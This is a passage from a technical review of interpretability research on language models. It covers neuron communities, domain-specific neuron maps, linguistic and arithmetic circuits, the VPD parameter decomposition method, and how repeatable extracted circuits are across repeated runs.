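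Yu and colleagues tested whether the modules' average activations can be used to predict what kind of text the model is reading. Using only the averages from ten modules in the 7B model, a simple classifier assigned 75.4% of held-out texts to the right category, compared with 14% for guessing. Groups from k-means gave 70.7%, and groups from a faster variant of k-means gave 73.4%. So the new objective helps, but it improves accuracy by only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points over plain clustering.

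Predicting the topic from a group's activity doesn't show that the group affects the model's output, and Yu and colleagues did no ablations to test whether it does. Experiments by Shilov and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They also tried choosing neurons by activation alone, and the resulting communities covered 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. They tested small groups at a single token, so large modules could still have a function. But the result does suggest that a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence on the next word.

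### A map of 46 tasks

Han and colleagues started with eight tasks on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. They chose these four domains because neuroscientists have linked them to different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers added up each neuron's first-order attribution over the pairs. In six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

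The average overlap, measured by the raw Jaccard index, was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. One diagram in the paper shows rescaled values, but the statistics don't use them. Chance would give about 0.05% for sets of this size, so even tasks from different domains share around 60 times as many neurons as random sets would. An index of 12.9% means that two tasks have only about 23% of their top neurons in common, and 3.0% means about 6%.

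The contrast also depends on how many neurons one counts:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues infer that the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking, and that including more of the ranking adds weaker neurons that many tasks share. The rising chance level explains only a small part of the change.

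Some of the overlap within domains comes from tasks that are nearly the same. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and its noun, eight of the formal tasks are variations on adding and multiplying, and seven of the nine physical tasks use one template. Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could explain the whole pattern. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while grouping them by text similarity scored 0.39 at best. So the domains reflect more than wording, although a list with fewer near-duplicates would probably show less overlap within each.

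For the ablations, while the model worked on one task, the researchers gave the top neurons for another the values they would have had on the alternative prompt. The drops in accuracy, which averaged 25.9 percentage points within domains and 2.5 across them, differed a good deal between domains:

| Source of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
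|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs, so it largely determines the average. If each domain had equal weight, the drop would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns is not statistically significant.

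The size of these drops also depends on the intervention, because values from the alternative prompt push the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, using average values instead. The drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Both were still well above the 0.6 points lost in other domains, so the choice of intervention affects the overall pattern less than it affects the size of the drops.

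As a control, the researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-2 small, which can't do most of the tasks. To score on a pair, the model had to get both prompts right, which happens 25% of the time by guessing. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57, which was borderline significant. The prompts and the method alone therefore don't produce four separate domains. Han and colleagues conclude that the structure depends on being able to solve the tasks. The control can't establish that by itself, because GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and wasn't instruction-tuned. Testing a large model on tasks it fails would be a better control.

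### Whether language and arithmetic have separate circuits

The language row in the table above shows the clearest separation, because disabling the neurons for a language task lowers scores in other domains by only half a point. Two studies of circuits, which compare edges between attention heads and whole MLPs, have more complicated results.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) examined five base models with two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as verb agreement and plurals of made-up words, and five required facts or reasoning, such as naming a capital or keeping track of objects. They scored edges with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and took the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance. If the models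 had one network for language, the circuits for linguistic form should overlap heavily with each other and little with the rest. The median overlap was 0.15 between two circuits for linguistic form, 0.11 between two circuits for facts or reasoning, and 0.11 between circuits of different kinds. In Llama-3 8B, they added symbolic sums like "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating random tokens, neither of which involves language. The circuits for these overlapped with the linguistic ones by 0.09 on average, not much below the usual level.

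They then measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the performance on one task survives when only the circuit for another is left working. This measure did separate the two kinds of task. The median was 0.11 from one linguistic task to another and 0.14 among the other tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two kinds. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the linguistic ones together. Still, a circuit for one linguistic task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another, far less than we would expect from a shared language module.

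Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied arithmetic with tasks that separate the input a model reads from the operation it performs. In one task the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3", in another it does the same sum written in words, and in a third it only spells out the expression. Across five models with up to about eight billion parameters, the two calculation tasks had similar circuits, while calculating and spelling out had little structural overlap even with the same expression, so the operation mattered more than the way the expression was written. They conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are "largely dissociated", which agrees with the neuron map of Han and colleagues.

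Their cross-task scores show that the separation is lopsided. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with the top 2.5% of edges:

| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Category words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
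| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category words | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

A score above 1 means that the circuit alone does better than the full model, because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. The arithmetic circuit recovers almost none of the performance on the three linguistic tasks. The linguistic circuits recover 0.23 to 0.29 of the performance on sums in digits, where the arithmetic circuit itself recovers only 0.60. The range is similar in Llama-3.1-8B (0.17 to 0.34) but much lower in Gemma-2-2B (0.02 to 0.09). The circuit for spelling out does even better on sums, despite the low overlap. Much of that transfer disappears with smaller circuits, cut to the size each task needs, so the fixed 2.5% probably included edges that spelling doesn't require. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few influential edges support several tasks.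 If so, two circuits with low overlap may still depend on each other.

They also looked for shared circuits in tasks that involve working out structure, where overlap seemed most likely. One task is to identify which operation comes first in "6 + 2 * 5", and another is to identify how the words are grouped in "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, each task's circuit scored less than 0.2 on the other task.

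All three groups find that language and arithmetic share little, but they disagree on whether language tasks belong together. Han and colleagues find that language tasks overlap ten times as much with each other as with other domains (9.9% against 1.0%), while Hanna and colleagues find almost no difference. One likely reason is the size of the nodes. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues extracted contained every MLP in the model, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another. Two tasks can share such an edge and still rely on different neurons in each MLP.

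Circuit size probably also helps explain why the results differ. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with single neurons, overlap was low everywhere and no language network appeared. But those circuits were much larger than the edge circuits. They were roughly comparable in size to the circuits of whole heads and MLPs, which included about a quarter of the model. At that size, chance alone gives an overlap of 0.14. The contrast Han and colleagues found also mostly disappears at a 5% cut-off. The few most influential neurons can be specialised even if the full set needed for a task is not, so the results may be compatible. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet applied both cut-offs to the same ones.

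### The missing comparison with fine-tuned versions

None of these five studies runs its extraction on both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Shilov and colleagues used one base model, and Hanna and colleagues used five. Yu and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, as did Han and colleagues apart from the GPT-2 control. Kisako and colleagues used base versions of Llama and Gemma but further-trained versions of Qwen3, so no model appears in both forms. Other researchers have compared neuron communities across Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model.

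Han and colleagues do address the question when they explain their choice of models. They say earlier work has shown that circuits are largely the same before and after instruction tuning, and they cite three papers. In one, Hanna and colleagues only speculate that tuned models would give similar results, citing the other two papers as support. In the second, Prakash and colleagues studied box tracking and found that the old circuit kept working after fine-tuning, but a new search found a much larger one. The third compared learned features. Neither of these last two papers tested whether the four domains stay separate.

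A first test of whether the communities in Llama-3.1-8B survive fine-tuning would take little work. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position in the network, so researchers could remove the same six neurons from the instruction-tuned version and check whether "an" still leads to a vowel. To learn whether the same communities would be found again, they would have to run the whole discovery process on the tuned model. They would also have to repeat it on the base model with fresh prompts, since Shilov and colleagues found the communities sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

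## Splitting a small language model's weights into components

The circuits and neuron communities described so far consist of neurons, attention heads or whole MLPs. The architecture fixes these parts before training, and they don't necessarily end up with one function each. A neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, and several heads can share one computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for parts in the weights themselves. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), comes largely from the interpretability company Goodfire. It doesn't require choosing a behaviour first, and it treats attention and MLPs in the same way.

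### Rank-one pieces

The method rewrites each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, here called a piece (Bushnaq and colleagues call it a subcomponent). Given an input vector $x$, a piece computes the number $v_c^\top x$, which measures how strongly the input points along the piece's read direction $v_c$. It then multiplies its write direction $u_c$ by that number and adds the result to the output. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, because networks often pack more functions into a matrix than it has dimensions.

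The same matrix can be split in many ways. For example, the matrix that returns any pair of numbers unchanged can be split into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It can also be split into a piece that writes the average of the two numbers in both places and a piece that adds half their difference to the first place and subtracts it from the second. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece for each input, while the second needs both. The best split therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as its weights.

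VPD searches for a split that meets four demands:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third demand rules out splits that look good but don't reflect how the model works. For example, one could create a separate piece for every text in the training data, tune it to give the right output on that text, and put the rest of the weights into one last piece. The model would then need only one piece per text, but the pieces would be a lookup table. This split fails the third demand because switching some of the supposedly unneeded pieces back on would ruin the output.

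VPD had two predecessors, both tested mainly on toy networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced APD (attribution-based parameter decomposition), whose components could each take up as much memory as the whole network. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* presents SPD (stochastic parameter decomposition), which replaced those components with rank-one pieces and tested the pieces by removing them at random.

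### Random and adversarial removals

During training, a helper network takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The training procedure then multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and fully on, depending on $r$. The pieces and the helper network train together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

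- The random reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model, with $r$ drawn at random.
- The adversarial reconstruction loss is the same divergence, but an optimiser picks the values of $r$ that make it as large as possible.
- The importance loss adds up $g^p$ over all pieces. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a simple count of the pieces in use.
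- The frequency loss charges extra for pieces that matter often. If a piece's importances over a batch add up to $s$, the charge is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$.
- The remainder loss is the squared size of the difference between $W$ and the sum of its pieces. The remainder itself stays in the model as an extra piece with importance 0, so the first demand holds exactly.

A rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated functions, and the frequency loss discourages this. Suppose a piece matters on 100 tokens, 50 for each function. Splitting it in two doesn't change the importance loss, since one half is still needed on each token, but it reduces the frequency loss from about 666 to 567.

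Random removals aren't enough to show that pieces are unimportant, because removing certain combinations of them may still change the output a great deal. Suppose a model has 100 pieces with importance 0, of which 50 each raise the score of some word by 1 and 50 each lower it by 1. The effects cancel out when all the pieces are on and nearly cancel under random masks, which typically move the score by about 3. An optimiser can move it by 50 by keeping the first 50 pieces and removing the rest.

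However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness. Circuits that are idle on a given input probably still add a little noise, and a precise enough choice of removals could make the noise add up in the same way. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore require the optimiser to use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text.

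### The decomposed model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available. On average, 205 of those it used had non-zero importance at any one token.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Share of pretraining needed to reach the same loss |
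|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces on, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with non-zero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

When the model keeps only the pieces it supposedly needs, it predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. That is a substantial loss, though such a model still writes broadly similar text. Adversarial removals do more damage. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160 steps. The decomposition therefore meets the third demand only approximately, and Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible.

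They compared VPD with transcoders, which are wider substitutes for MLPs that imitate them with only a few units active at a time. VPD gave a lower prediction loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, to copy each MLP's output, for the same number of active parts under three ways of counting them. But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which the comparison also measures. When transcoders were trained on final predictions too, the best of them did better than VPD, raising the loss by 0.18 compared with 0.32 to 0.42.

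Those transcoders had received the original model's activations as input. When each one instead received activations containing the errors of the earlier substitutes, they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's loss stayed in the same range as before. The transcoders had apparently adapted to the first test condition, so their low loss there is weak evidence that they copied what the MLPs do.

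VPD's pieces also depend less than a transcoder's units on how many the researcher allows. Larger transcoders tend to split a general unit into several narrow ones, so the number in use grows with the number available. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces in every run, though the number available ranged from half to four times the usual. These totals were counted differently from the 9,972 figure.

### Attention patterns shared between heads

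Transcoders replace only MLPs. VPD also splits the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Within one head, the attention score between the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top x_t)\,(u_c^\top R\, u_{c'})\,(v_{c'}^\top x_s).$$

The first factor is the response of query piece $c$ at the current token, and the last is the response of key piece $c'$ at the earlier token. The middle factor is the strength of the pair in that head, where $R$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

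In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would normally call it the previous-token head and make it a node in their graph. In VPD's decomposition, one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, produce this pattern in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to collect mostly different information from the tokens they attend to, although the evidence is weak.

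Another query piece in this layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there", mainly in two heads, to detect phrases like "there is". The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a pair that, in most of the layer's heads, directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. Comparing single heads before and after fine-tuning could easily give a wrong picture of functions like these, because each head carries only part of them.

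### From pieces to a dependency graph

To draw a graph for a prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues make each node a piece at a particular token. The strength of an edge from piece $c'$ to a later piece $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'},$$

where $a_c = v_c^\top x$ is a piece's response to its input. The star means that they block the gradient from flowing through any other piece, so the edge measures only the direct effect. Because most prompts involve hundreds of pieces, they then search for a smaller set that is enough for one chosen prediction.

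In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A search using adversarial removals kept 150 nodes. The strongest route starts at "princess", passes through an MLP in the first layer, and uses attention in the last layer to carry gender information to the next token. Removing that route's final attention piece from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". A second route starts at "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun after the verb.

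A search without adversarial or random removals kept only six nodes, which belong to the same two routes. With everything else off, they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the full model does, so a standard faithfulness test would rate this circuit as excellent. But when an optimiser chose which of the other nodes to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six nodes can produce "her" but can't suppress other nodes that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, because they passed only standard faithfulness tests. Their larger graph isn't complete either, because adversarial removals lower its probability for "her" to 0.443.

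For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 nodes, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same position. This gives a Jaccard index of 0.44. The two prompts differ only in gender, but the two searches also penalised graph size differently. When the model ran on the princess prompt with only the six nodes from the small prince graph, it predicted "his", so the male pronoun may be its default.

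The edge strengths are gradient-based estimates, so they can be far too low, for example where an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. The graph shows which components influence others, but one can't compute the model's output from it.

### Grouping pieces into components

A piece belongs to a single matrix, while a function usually involves several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group pieces that tend to matter on the same tokens, unlike the weight clustering of small image networks, which used connection strength. They look for the grouping with the lowest description cost:

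$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right).$$

$k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one of the $k$ groups, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to each piece that a reader then has to inspect. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, $\alpha$ is 2, and two single pieces each matter on 100 tokens. Kept separate, they add about 3,060 to the total. Merging them lowers this to about 2,595 if they have 50 tokens in common, but raises it to about 3,290 if they have only 10 in common, in which case they stay separate.

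One resulting component responds to opening angle brackets and has value pieces in two attention layers. In "< u , v >", these pieces help carry information about the open bracket to the point where the model predicts the closing one. Components like this are the closest VPD comes to modules, but the evidence that they work separately is preliminary. On a rough measure of how often two MLP pieces drive the same neurons at the same time, many strong interactions were between pieces of the same component. Others involved a few pieces that interact with nearly every other piece.

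The grouping can't combine pieces that work at different tokens, as query and key pieces often do. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the components, because they found most pieces interpretable on their own.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece does what its activity suggests, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that matters mostly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o", while its predictions after ordinary colons were largely unchanged. This is causal evidence that the read direction responds to emoticons rather than to colons in general.

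LoRA trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with less disturbance to other text than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, it did better than the hand edit on the surrounding words, which were part of its training, but worse on text in general. LoRA also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers chose its training examples by where the piece mattered. They describe the case as cherry-picked, because the model has several pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

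### Obstacles to comparing two versions of a model

Any comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version needs a baseline for how much the pieces differ when they are extracted again from the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. The average was 0.28 for whole pieces, which match only if both directions do. With their usual training, per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61, but transcoders trained on final predictions did slightly worse than VPD.

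Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. It matters a great deal for tracking change, because separate runs on the models before and after fine-tuning would produce largely different pieces even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The researchers suggest either keeping the base model's pieces fixed and describing how each training update strengthens, weakens or alters them, or decomposing only the difference between the two sets of weights.

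Size is another obstacle, since Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times as large as the decomposed model. The paper doesn't report the computing time, but the layer sizes it lists imply that the helper network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model. The decomposition also processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used in pretraining. Several settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model.

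Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single matrices from larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's pieces, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with pieces from their own method. VPD needs a lot of tuning, so a test by researchers with a competing method may not show it at its best. Their method trains pieces to reproduce their matrix's output and ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations. It works on a matrix from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, but drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because training for this gave mixed or worse results in their tests.

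Cao and colleagues also leave the comparison of base and fine-tuned models to future work. No scholarly study appears to apply parameter decomposition to such a pair, so the method's value for tracking what fine-tuning changes is untested.

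## How repeatable an extracted circuit is

Circuits need a re-extraction baseline as much as VPD's pieces do. Two runs of circuit discovery often return different heads, MLPs and edges, even though the architecture fixes the set of parts available to both.

Like activation patching, the methods below use pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. For verb agreement, a pair might be "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Cutting an edge means replacing the value it carries with the sender's output on the corrupted prompt.

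### Three ways to choose edges

The oldest of the three methods is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, cutting one edge at a time and running the model again. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph, the cut of edge $e$ becomes permanent when

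$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

$D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the prompts, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

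ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. The circuit it finds can also depend on the order of the tests. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC cuts the one it tests first, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order affected their results.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the repeated runs by applying first-order attribution to edges. Their method, EAP (edge attribution patching), scores the edge from part $u$ to part $v$ as

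$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(x).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt $x$. The researcher averages the scores over all pairs and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. But the estimates are rough, and in a small model that completes code documentation, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. EAP still recovered manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

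EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced, averages the gradient over $m$ points on a straight line from the corrupted input $x'$ to the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

The points in between are blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. In the earlier example of an invented neuron whose activation drops from 2 to 0.5, the true effect was −1 and the single gradient gave −0.5. Averaging five gradients gives −0.86 if the activation moves evenly along the line. Hanna and colleagues use five points, which takes roughly five times as many gradient computations as EAP. Wang and colleagues use this method to study fine-tuning on arithmetic.

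Activations often move by different amounts at each step, so Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, multiply each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step. They tested this variant, CEAP, on three tasks in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts often overlapped more under CEAP than under EAP-IG, and otherwise overlapped about as much, so some of the instability comes from the scoring formula.

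### How far repeated extractions overlap

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the re-extraction baseline by bootstrapping: drawing prompts at random from a dataset, with repeats allowed, and rerunning the whole extraction. The researchers did this 100 times for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.56. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning had little effect on their stability.

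The mean overlap was 0.79 with new datasets from the same source. It isn't obvious why this is so much higher than the overlap with resamples of one dataset, since two resamples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. A baseline measured with one procedure therefore can't be used for another.

Part of the instability comes from using a cut-off to turn edge scores into yes-or-no choices. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of cutting an edge typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. With this much variation, edges near the cut-off can easily swap places. The circuits were also small, with 3 to 33 edges in the tuned Llama model across settings. Replacing one edge in a ten-edge circuit lowers the index to 9/11, or 0.82, and replacing two lowers it to 0.67. The researchers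 tentatively suggest a mean overlap above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would be a strict test for circuits this small.

Changing the extraction settings can alter a circuit more than changing the data. On the task with years, one combination of averaging and patching choices produced a circuit in the tuned Llama model that overlapped by only 0.086 with the median circuit across settings. Two models therefore need to be compared with identical settings, because otherwise the differences between their circuits would mostly reflect the settings.

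The extracted circuit also depends on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that there may be no single circuit that covers a task that can be phrased in countless ways. But low overlap can also occur when the underlying computation is the same.

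### Different edges for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by varying the frequency of the words in its prompts while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target, as in "A B C D … A B C" followed by "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the pretraining data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed all four bands in natural proportions. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

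| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

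In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits extracted for the same word-frequency band overlap by only 0.385, while a circuit for rare words and one for common words overlap by about 0.37. The difference is statistically reliable but very small, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that rare and common words use separate mechanisms.

The accuracy columns suggest that it hardly affects what the circuits do. In Pythia-1.4b, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word ones, which probably explains the gap. In a repeat of the experiment with verb agreement, the imbalance went the other way in four of the five models.

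The researchers call the edges that appeared in all five conditions the universal core. By itself, the core kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition kept none of the full circuit's accuracy by themselves. Only 1% of them reappeared in all three extractions for their condition, compared with 57% to 82% of core edges.

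The researchers also report that "band-specific" edges, which they define as edges found in only one condition, help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own when added to the core. However, the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, so the test seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. The test still supports the main result, but it nearly restates the accuracy columns.

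The clearest evidence comes from extracting a circuit three times within the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions. Yet across the five models, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their usual accuracy when tested on the prompts from another extraction for the same band. The researchers conclude that ACDC samples from a large set of valid subgraphs. When several routes can do the same job, slight differences in the prompts determine which one ACDC keeps. The experiments don't establish whether the model has several complete, independent routes or one redundant route that can be trimmed in many ways.

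A test that doesn't use circuits supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced one prompt's residual stream at the last token with that of a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that their procedure could tell two real mechanisms apart, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or look up an answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. Circuits extracted for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and those for different rules by 0.21. The extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the method can recognise a large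 difference, but naturally trained models may have subtler ones.

### Testing edges or whole parts

The result also depends on which edges the researcher keeps active during the test. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B. An edge-level test keeps only that edge, while a source-level test keeps all of A's outgoing edges, including those to C and D, even if the extraction method rejected them. Most circuit studies use something like the source-level test.

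In Pythia-1.4b, the universal core scored about 0.12 in the edge-level test and 0.97 in the source-level test. The more lenient source-level test made a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It would also miss rewiring after fine-tuning, because a head could send its output to new places and still pass. Showing that the old edges still work requires the edge-level test.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

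Using whole heads and MLPs as nodes makes circuits more repeatable, but at a cost. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, taking the top 10% of nodes. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared for at least half the prompts. They then measured consistency, the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, and specificity, how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. The results cover six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters:

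| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so their consistency largely reflects parts that every task uses. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. A high overlap between a base and a tuned model may likewise be weak evidence about the task being studied. Comparing it with the overlap between unrelated tasks would help show how much of it is specific to that task.

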